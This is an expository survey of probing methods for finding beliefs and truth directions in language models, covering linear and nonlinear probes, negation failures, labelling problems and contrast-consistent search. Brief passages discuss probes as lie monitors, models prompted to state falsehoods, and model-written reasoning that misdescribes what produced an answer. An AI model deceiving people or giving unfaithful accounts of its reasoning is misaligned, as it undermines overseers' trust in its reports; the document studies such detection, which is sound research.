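# Linear and richer probes as ways of finding beliefs in language models

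## What a probe reads and what would count as finding a belief

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from the internal activity of a larger model. Probes spread through language research between about 2015 and 2019, when several groups tested whether classifiers could recover a verb's tense or a sentence's length from the internals of translation and sentence models. More recently, researchers have used probes to look for what a language model believes, which is harder. The simplest probes are linear, which means they multiply the numbers inside the model by fixed weights and add up the results. Some researchers think a more flexible probe would do better. Judging that requires some idea of what information a probe receives and what would count as a belief in a language model. This section uses the statement "Paris is the capital of France" to illustrate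 both.

### From text to activations

A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Most short, common words are single tokens, so "Paris is the capital of France." is about seven tokens, including the full stop.

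The model swaps each token for a list of numbers, thousands long in a large model, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things to each token's list. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, with more weight on some than on others. Then a small neural network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the list for that token alone. Both steps add their result to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this, leaving out some rescaling, as

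$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, that is, the list of numbers for one token at that depth. The running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for what comes next.

Information in these models flows only forwards, so the activation over a token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In "Paris is the capital of France.", the activations over "Paris" cannot contain a judgement of whether the statement is true, because the statement could still end in any way. The first token whose activations can contain one is "France", which is followed by the full stop. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) give this as their reason for probing the end of a sentence. In early tests, it made little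 difference which of the two tokens they used.

That argument shows only where a judgement could sit. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for one by experiment. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2-13B two example statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true, and copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time. Some of these copies pushed the answer towards TRUE, including copies over the city's name and at the very end of the prompt, where the answer takes shape. Copies over "Canada" and its full stop did too. Those tokens are identical in both runs, so the difference in their activations must have come from the city's name. Similar swaps in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) suggest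 that in a DeepSeek model the content of a sentence moves to its full stop within about the first four layers.

Even so, the last token may not hold all the relevant information. Marks and Tegmark found the pattern less regular in the largest LLaMA model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, list reliance on the last token among the field's flawed assumptions. A signal that arises at "France" may not last until the full stop.

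### Three choices in every probe

A probe gets the activation and never the text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare it to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone accepts a claim. A linear probe computes a score

$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

and answers "true" when the score is above zero. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the weights were 1.5 and −1, and $b$ were 0. An activation of (2, 1) would score 2 and count as true, while (−1, 1) would score −2.5 and count as false. Training consists of adjusting the weights until the answers match the labels on a set of examples. The weights together pick out a direction in the space of activations.

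In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) treats the representation, the classifier and the property as separate parts of a probing experiment, and the researcher chooses each one.

The first choice is which activations to read. The LLaMA model that Levinstein and Herrmann studied has 60 layers, so seven tokens produce 420 activations. A probe can use one of these or combine many.

The function a probe applies to a model's activations may be a weighted sum, or a small neural network that can also respond to combinations of activations. It may also be much larger. Researchers have trained whole language models to answer questions about another model's activations.

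Finally, a probe needs a target. Belief is an awkward one because nobody has a list of a model's beliefs to train on. Most researchers use labels for what is true instead and hope that the model's beliefs match them. Others train on logical consistency between answers, or add a third label for statements that the model's training doesn't settle as true or false.

A probe can therefore be "richer than linear" in three ways: it can use a nonlinear function, read more tokens, or choose among more answers. The 2023 probe by Azaria and Mitchell, which Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt, was a four-layer neural network that read a single token and sorted statements into true and false. The probe that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose is linear, since its scores are weighted sums, but it reads every token in the statement and has three possible answers. It is hard to tell which probe is more ambitious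 just from knowing that only the first is nonlinear. If the second does better, the extra tokens or the third answer may be the reason.

### What a belief would be

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) applies vocabulary from philosophy of mind to AI systems. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Paris is the capital of France" and its French translation express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing that it is true or wanting it to be true. Someone campaigning to move the French capital to Lyon believes that Paris is the capital but wants that to change. Credence is degree of belief. A credence of 0.99 that Paris is the capital is near certainty, while a credence of 0.5 treats the proposition as equally likely to be true or false.

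To find a belief, a method must detect more than the concepts involved. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" both involve Paris, capitals and France, so a method that detects only those concepts cannot tell the two sentences apart. It must also detect more than the proposition, since a model may represent the proposition as a supposition ("suppose that Paris were the capital") or as somebody's goal.

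Chalmers also separates active beliefs from stored ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, active beliefs would be in the activations and stored beliefs in the weights, the fixed numbers that training leaves behind. There is some evidence that the MLPs store facts. In a 2022 experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers altered one middle layer of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then recommended flying to Rome to see it. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", as we would expect if it believed the tower was there.

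These probes read activations, so they can detect only active beliefs, and only once some text has brought them up. Chalmers points out that a model's verdict on many issues depends on how the prompt is worded. On those issues, a probe may well read a judgement that the prompt has just produced, with no settled opinion behind it.

From here on, "belief" means an internal state that represents a proposition as true and guides what the model does. It is an open question whether models have beliefs, and some philosophers doubt that they do. Herrmann and Levinstein picture a belief as an internal tag that the model attaches to a sentence and uses in deciding what to write. They propose four tests for it: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

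### Four things that look alike

"Paris is the capital of France" is true, a capable model presumably believes it, the model will write it when asked, and any sensible character in a story believes it too. A probe that classifies the statement as true could be detecting any of these facts, whatever its mathematical form. We can tell which one it detects only in unusual situations where they differ. The table below lists some imagined situations, with a character called Marie in the prompt, and assumes for the sake of argument that the model has beliefs.

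| Situation | Is Paris the capital? | Does the model believe so? | Does the model write so? | Does Marie believe so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| France moved its capital to Lyon after the model's training ended | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Bad training data taught the model "Lyon", and the prompt tells it to write "Paris" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The prompt tells the model to give wrong answers | yes | yes | no | yes |
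| Somebody has misled Marie | yes | yes | yes | no |

In a data set of easy facts, what the model believes almost always matches other things a probe could track, such as whether the statement is true. So a probe can score perfectly on it while tracking something other than belief.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad illustrate the gap between truth and belief with the statement that the city of Bissau is in Congo. The statement is false, but a model that had no information about Bissau in its training data may have no belief about it. A probe trained on labels taken from a map learns the labeller's knowledge as much as the model's.

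A probe meant to detect truth may instead detect how likely the text is, since a model has a probability for every continuation, whether or not it writes it. For statements like "The city of Paris is in France", Marks and Tegmark found that truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave the text, so a probe for likely text would look like a probe for truth. When the statements contained "not", the correlation was −0.63, because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France.

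*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes linear probes on Mistral-7B, a small open model, as it read short stories paired with a statement. One set of probes predicted whether the protagonist believed the statement, and another predicted whether the statement was true from the view of an "oracle" who knows the whole story. Both sets worked at the final token, but they used different directions. A probe trained only on stories where the protagonist and the oracle agree could learn either direction.

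### Why not ask the model?

Asking a model what it believes is easy, and it works for the Paris example. But the answer is more output from a system trained to produce plausible text and then text that people like. Levinstein and Herrmann note that nothing in that training requires the model's reports to draw on an internal record of its beliefs. The reports only need to look reasonable. Anything in the prompt can also change the answer, including how the question is worded. Having the model write out its reasoning first doesn't solve this problem because, as Chalmers reports, the written reasoning often misdescribes what led to the answer.

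Economists discourage people from misreporting their beliefs by paying them for accuracy. Under one scheme, someone who announces credence $x$ in a claim receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it is true and $1-x^2$ if it is false, so reporting their actual credence maximises their expected payment. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a language model cannot collect the money and gives no clear sign of caring about it. They add that models offer little behaviour besides text, though this point has weakened since 2024 because models now operate software over long tasks. Their argument for studying a model's internals holds up better. Researchers can inspect every activation in a model and change it at will, which nobody can do with a person.

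Still, a probe has to do better than simply asking the model, and in some of the settings that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested, common probes did worse.

### How to score a probe

Suppose a probe gives four true statements the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four false ones 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the threshold for labeling a statement true is 0.5, the probe gets three of each right, so its accuracy, the share of correct answers, is 75%. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases, here false statements, that the probe labels positive. One of the four false statements scored above 0.5, so the rate is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves accuracy at 75% and lowers the false positive rate to zero, but the probe then misses two true statements instead of one.

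AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The example has 16 such pairs, and the true statement scores higher in 14 of them (the true statements at 0.6 and 0.4 both score below the false one at 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe detects a real difference between the classes but scores it in the wrong direction.

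A probe with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose a probe monitors 10,000 statements for lies, so that a lie is now the positive case, and ten of them are lies. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe would raise about a hundred false alarms and catch at most ten lies.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If the true statements had scored 0.54, 0.53, 0.51 and 0.49 and the false ones 0.52, 0.48, 0.47 and 0.46, it would still be 0.875. AUROC therefore cannot show that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a credence of 0.9 in the model. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that the model may be uncertain, or the probe may be unable to classify the statement.

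## Probes trained on true and false statements

Researchers usually train a truth probe using a few hundred or a few thousand statements that are clearly true or false, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" (true) and "The giant anteater is a fish" (false). They feed the statements to a language model one at a time, record the activation over the last token at some layer, and fit a probe that separates the true statements from the false ones. If the probe also works on statements unlike those in its training set, its weights may point along a truth direction, a direction in activation space that separates true from false in general. Most of the dispute since 2023 has been about how often that happens and what else such a direction could be.

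### Logistic and difference-in-means probes

A logistic probe turns a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A linear probe's score is $w \cdot h + b$, which is converted to a probability $p$ that the statement is true. A score of 2 becomes $p = 0.88$, and a score of −2.5 becomes 0.08. The training loss is $-\ln p$ for each true statement and $-\ln(1-p)$ for each false one, so an output of 0.88 gives a loss of 0.13 if the statement is true and 2.13 if it is false. An algorithm adjusts $w$ and $b$ in small steps until the average loss stops falling.

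The probe's output looks like a credence, but training penalizes only the probe, not the language model. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices using tips from an uncle who is always wrong. This person can forecast very well by reversing each tip, but the forecasts will be the opposite of what the uncle believes.

The second common recipe takes the average activation of the true statements and subtracts the average activation of the false ones:

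$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

The threshold can then be set halfway between the two averages. Marks and Tegmark argue for this difference-in-means probe because a logistic probe can find a direction that classifies well but isn't the direction along which truth moves the activations. Suppose truth shifts an activation by +1 or −1 along the first axis, and an unrelated feature, perhaps how formal the sentence is, shifts it by a varying amount $t$ along the diagonal. True statements then lie at $(1+t,\ t)$ and false ones at $(-1+t,\ t)$. If $t$ varies enough, a logistic probe learns weights proportional to (1, −1), which cancel out formality and separate the classes perfectly. The difference in means is proportional to (1, 0), which matches the direction of truth but misclassifies some very formal and very informal sentences. The logistic probe is therefore better for classification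 in this example, but the difference-in-means direction is the better guess for pushing activations from "false" to "true".

### What "not" can do to a probe

The table uses an imaginary model whose activations have only two numbers. It lists four statements, their activations, and their scores from two difference-in-means probes. The first probe was trained only on the two affirmative statements, so its weights are (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). The second was trained on all four statements. The true ones average (1, 0) and the false ones average (−1, 0), so its weights are (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0).

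| Statement | True? | Activation | Score from weights (2, 4) | Score from weights (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan. | no | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | yes | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France. | no | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The first probe gets both negations wrong, and the second probe gets all four statements right. The second number in each activation is positive whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France, even if the sentence contains "not". The first probe relies heavily on this number because it perfectly separates true from false among affirmative statements and varies more than the first number.

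Switching to a logistic probe wouldn't help, because it would learn the same direction from the two affirmative statements. Training wouldn't push a neural network to do better either, because relying on the second number doesn't increase its error on those two examples.

### The negation failure, 2023–2024

The first probe to run into this trouble was Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 nonlinear network, which had four layers and was trained on activations from Facebook's OPT-6.7b. Their dataset had 6,084 statements on six topics: animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. To check that the network had not just learned facts about a topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, where it did well.

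Later that year Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the network for LLaMA 30b, keeping the best of ten attempts for each topic and layer. The best probes were right on 81% to 83% of plain scientific statements, depending on the layer. On negated versions of those statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. Adding the plain versions and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated test statements only to between 53% and 60%.

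The first figures are below 50%, so the probes must have ranked many of the negated statements backwards, as the first Paris probe does. A probe that had instead learned "true and contains no negation" would call every negated statement false, and would be right about half the time because about half of them are false. On negated statements about companies, accuracy was 43% to 56%, so the reversal was not uniform.

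Marks and Tegmark suspected that confusing data was part of the problem. They used templates to write simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words, and which of two numbers is larger. They trained linear probes on one set and tested them on others, in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", together with their "smaller than" counterparts, classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, even though the two sets share neither subject nor wording.

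Including opposites in the training data improved transfer on average, as the Paris example would suggest, but model size also mattered. The "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model, but along a shared direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, put the pattern into a formula. They approximate the activation of a statement as

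$$h \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau q\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for the statement's data set, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $q$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction. The vector $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. In the Paris example, $\mu$ is zero, $t_G$ is (1, 0) and $t_P$ is (0, 2). When all the training statements are affirmative, $q$ is always 1, so a probe finds the sum of the two vectors and has no way to tell them apart.

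Bürger and colleagues estimated $t_G$ and $t_P$ at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B by least squares. Along $t_G$, true statements separated from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements. Along $t_P$, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. After averaging removed the variation unrelated to truth, the two directions explained over 60% of what remained. Adding statements with "and", statements with "or" and German translations revealed no third direction of comparable size. Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 models had a similar two-dimensional truth subspace. In the raw activations, however, the two directions account for only about 10% of the variation, so most of the variation between statements is unrelated to their truth.

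Bürger and colleagues used this to build a classifier that first learns $t_G$ and a separate direction for polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated). It classified 93.9% of statements correctly on topics held out of training. An ordinary logistic probe trained on the same balanced mixture got 94.6%, and a difference-in-means probe got 92.2%. So the accuracy on new topics seems to come mostly from including negated statements in training, and little from the classifier's special method. The classifier had a clearer advantage on new kinds of sentence, such as those with "and" and "or".

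After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Some features in the activations therefore correlate with truth on only one topic.

### How general truth directions are

More recent papers find linear truth directions in many models but differ on how far these directions generalize. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the negation failure to the language model rather than the probe. They trained four kinds of probe, three linear ones and a small neural network, only on affirmative statements and tested them on their negations. With Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They passed on four topics with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with its instruction-tuned version.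 In the more capable models, the kind of probe made almost no difference. However, the pass mark was very low, since they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

Bao and colleagues also checked whether training a probe could produce a truth direction even if the model had none. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and retrained the probes on statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real weights, so the probes detect something the model acquired in training.

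The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted logistic probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. From layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on the negations of these statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false negations above true ones. By the middle layers, they ranked the negations correctly.

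They then measured how much of the truth-related variation each of Bürger's two directions explains. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in later layers $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. The two-dimensional subspace looks like an intermediate stage in the computation, which Bürger and colleagues observed because they read layer 12. Bao and colleagues read the same model family at layers 12 and 13, so they may have underestimated how well its truth direction generalizes to negations.

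None of this fully accounts for the original failure. Levinstein and Herrmann read layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, where the general direction should have become dominant many layers earlier. Perhaps their older model never formed one, or their messier statements caused the failure. Reading the last word instead of the full stop is a less likely cause, since this made little difference in their early tests.

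Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work it takes to judge a statement. A probe trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", transferred well to statements about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25. Transfer was much worse between counting statements. A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored only 0.57 on similar statements with five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information about whether they were true, but along a different direction.

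As the arithmetic problems got longer, true and false statements overlapped more. This may not be a failure of the probes, because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could solve the problems. If a model can't work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) while reading the statement, it has no belief about the answer for a probe to find.

Asking the model whether a statement is correct also changes the truth directions. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple statements about cities, the truth directions were almost perpendicular to the ones found without the question, and probes trained without the question did much worse at some layers. But with the question, probes trained on sums transferred better to statements about cities. This is consistent with the concern that a prompt can produce the judgement that a probe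 then detects.

Angles between directions can be misleading. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) points out that activations vary along only a few of the thousands of available directions. Two probes can therefore differ a lot along the other directions and still sort statements the same way. When Ying and colleagues weighted each direction by how much the activations vary along it, the similarity between two probes predicted almost exactly how well one would do on the other's data ($R^2 = 0.98$, where 1 is perfect prediction), compared with 0.56 for the ordinary angle. So the accuracy losses that Poulis and colleagues measured are better evidence of a change than the near-perpendicular angles.

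Their main experiment covered five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and widely shared ethical judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a linear probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. These probes did little better than guessing on two sets of lies, but a single probe trained on all the data did well on every set.

Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement finds a mixture of them. They trained probes on all the data together, removed the directions those probes found, and then trained new probes on one kind of statement at a time. The new probes could still separate true from false statements of the kind they were trained on, but were close to chance on the other kinds.

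A probe trained jointly on every kind of statement could succeed by adding up several specialised directions, as Ying and colleagues note, so its success is limited evidence for a general truth direction. Success on a kind of statement absent from the training data would be stronger evidence, but the results on lies show that it can't be assumed.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller and colleagues found that superficial changes to how statements were presented made the true and false ones harder to separate, although we would expect a belief about a familiar fact to survive such changes. The separation degraded across probing methods, model families and data sets, even where the model usually gives the right answer on a standard benchmark.

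All these results come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, released by the end of 2024. If the trend that Bao and colleagues report continues, truth directions should be more consistent in today's stronger models, but these experiments can't confirm that. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating every claim of linearity for a particular model, layer, data set and definition of the property.

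The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. In one example, linear probes were trained on the activations of a small model that had learned from records of the board game Othello. They distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A poor score from a linear probe can therefore mean that the researcher should change the labels rather than use a richer probe.

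### The labelling problem

Levinstein and Herrmann observe that a probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on, and researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of. That excludes statements like "We are morally responsible for our choices" and "France is hexagonal". Nearly all the true statements that remain are also commonly believed, easy to verify, accepted by scientists and socially acceptable. A probe that detected any of these properties would therefore score about as well as one that detected truth.

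Mistaken labels make matters worse. Azaria and Mitchell's data includes, labeled as true, the statement that humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste and touch. Many textbooks say so, but it isn't clearly true, since people also sense balance and temperature. With enough labels like that, a probe for "found in textbooks" would match the labels better than a probe for truth.

Researchers looking for beliefs also need statements on subjects the language model has learned about, unlike the one about Bissau. Simple, famous facts are the safest choice, but they are also where truth and popularity are hardest to tell apart. More such facts won't help. People most want to use a probe on statements whose truth they don't know, and for those, truth and popularity are likely to differ.

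### Replies to the labelling problem

Truth can coincide with other properties of statements, and researchers can test these properties one at a time. Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth probes only detect probable text. They took text written by LLaMA-13B that made no factual claims, ended each passage with either the most probable or the hundredth most probable next token, and trained probes to tell these endings apart. The probes did well on Spanish translations, where truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95 in LLaMA-2-70B), but worse than guessing on some sets where true statements tend to be improbable. Truth probes therefore detect more than how probable the text is.

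The same approach could separate truth from common belief, using popular misconceptions that researchers can confidently label false. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, and they say their results can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". A test on misconceptions still couldn't distinguish truth from "accepted by experts", because researchers rely on experts to identify misconceptions. That would require statements on which we know the experts are wrong, and nobody has a reliable source of them.

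Transfer between very different subjects does more to rule out other explanations. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 also separates true from false statements about which country a city is in. Few people have ever had an opinion about that particular sum, so the probe is unlikely to be tracking what most people believe or what textbooks assert. It may still be tracking what is easy to verify, since sums are easy to check.

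Results on fiction, however, suggest that the probes track something other than truth. Probes trained on empirical facts classify statements such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, although the events never happened. This classification is correct if the sentence can be read as short for "In *The Lord of the Rings*, Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". But a probe for "asserted by authoritative texts" would give the same result without requiring that interpretation.

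Another reply is that a language model has more reason to represent some properties than others. A linear probe can pick out "true and written in the style of Wikipedia" only if the activations already hold that combination in a usable form, which seems unlikely. There is at least a candidate explanation for why a model would represent truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data that grouped true statements with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The model quickly memorised individual facts. Over much longer training, it also came to separate true from false along a linear direction, because knowing whether a text has been accurate so far helps to predict the rest of it. Experiments on ordinary pretrained models supported the pattern.

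This makes truth a more natural candidate than most of its rivals, but it doesn't exclude all of them. Popular misconceptions also tend to occur together, and a model can predict text better if it recognises what a certain kind of author would say. Tracking what a careful writer would assert could reduce prediction errors as much as tracking truth does.

Perhaps the most promising reply is to keep the undisputed statements and change their context. Ying and colleagues placed true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Because the user now expects false statements, they labelled the false ones honest and the true ones lies. On these reversed labels, a probe that tracked factual truth regardless of context should have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked what the prompt calls for should have an AUROC near 1. Probes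 trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, so they had apparently learned neither property in a form that still works under this instruction. The probe trained on all the data together also did well on this set, so it can't be detecting plain factual truth.

Researchers can run tests like this without labelling any disputed statements, and can use each test to distinguish truth from a different property that the probe might be tracking. The probes still need labelled statements for training. Contrast-consistent search trains a probe without truth labels by requiring its answers to a statement and its negation to be consistent.

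## Probes trained on consistency instead of labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS searches a language model for a feature that flips when a statement is negated. The researchers reasoned that few features other than truth would do this, so the search should find what the model takes to be true. If it does, people can train probes on statements whose truth they don't know.

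### From contrast pairs to a probe

In CCS, researchers write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, and so do a statement and its negation. The researchers run the language model on each text separately and record an activation, usually at the last token.

One text is true and the other false, but one also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this second difference, Burns and colleagues normalise the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and doing the same for "No". Suppose each activation had two numbers, where the first is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and the second is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No". True and false "Yes" texts then lie at (1, 5) and (−1, 5). If half of them are true, their average is (0, 5), and subtracting it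 leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The "No" texts end up at the same two points, so the activations now differ only by whether the text is true.

The probe turns each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$(1-p^+-p^-)^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

where $p^+$ is the output for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ the output for the "No" text. The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term, the confidence loss, is small only if at least one output is close to zero.

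| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9604 | 0.0001 | 0.9605 |

Levinstein and Herrmann point out that, as the second and third rows imply, a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 can always reduce its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, even if the model's credence is exactly 0.6. CCS can therefore show at best which answer a model favours, not how strongly.

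The loss also doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, so none of their probes could score below 50%. They suggest that conjunctions could resolve this ambiguity without labels, since "A and B" is true only if both parts are.

### What the original experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten data sets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the test tasks. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a general preference for one answer, were right 67.2% of the time. A logistic probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. For GPT-J, the only one of the six with the design that most current language models use, CCS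 was right 61.7% of the time and the model's own answers 56.0%.

One experiment by Burns and colleagues came closer to separating a model's knowledge from its output. Starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They note, though, that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual. The result also depended on applying CCS to the encoder, the half of UnifiedQA that processes the input. In the decoder, which produces the output, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

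It was also unclear how much the consistency loss contributed. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler method without it, a form of principal component analysis (PCA) that takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. This method reached 70.1% accuracy, so perhaps most of the accuracy came from the contrast pairs.

### A probe for the word "not"

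A probe could output 0.99 for every statement without "not" and 0.01 for every statement with it. Its loss would be 0.0001 on every pair, as good as the best row in the table. But it would classify every affirmative statement as true, so if only half of those statements are true, it would be right only half the time.

Levinstein and Herrmann got nearly this result in 2023. They trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30b with simple statements about science and companies, each paired with its negation. The losses were low, but accuracy ranged from 50% to 57% across training runs.

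| Layer (of 60) | Loss | Accuracy | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |

The probes at layers 56 and 60 had mostly learned to detect negation, while those at layer 52 had learned something else unrelated to truth.

Normalisation should have prevented this, and the probe's flexibility may help explain why it didn't. The probe used for the table is a small neural network with 100 hidden neurons. After normalisation, the affirmative and negated statements have the same average activation, so any linear probe gives the two groups the same average score and can't place all of one group above the threshold and all of the other below. A neural network can, if the groups still differ in another way, such as how widely their activations spread.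 But Levinstein and Herrmann describe the results of their other attempts as similar, so a linear probe might not have fixed the problem.

Their failure doesn't extend to CCS in general. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) reports results for linear CCS probes trained on the middle layer of Llama-2-7b. When the probes read the token containing the answer, they were 99% to 100% accurate on cities, Spanish translations and number comparisons. On two harder data sets that test inference and causal reasoning, accuracy was only 54% and 59%.

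### Consistency without truth

Levinstein and Herrmann also object that a probe could satisfy the consistency loss while tracking a property other than truth. The probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" always add up to 1, as they do for any property and its opposite. This objection is conceptual, so better probes and better normalisation wouldn't answer it.

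The property "true and commonly believed" is easier to exclude than the argument suggests, because the probe applies the same function to a statement and its negation. "The atomic number of lutetium is 71" is true but not commonly believed, and its negation is false. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would therefore give both an output near 0, for a consistency loss near 1. To avoid that loss, it would have to treat affirmative and negated statements differently. A probe for "believed by most people" avoids this problem on any subject where most people have an opinion. Requiring the probe's outputs to obey more laws of probability would exclude more properties, but a probe that tracked the opinions of any coherent person would still meet those requirements.

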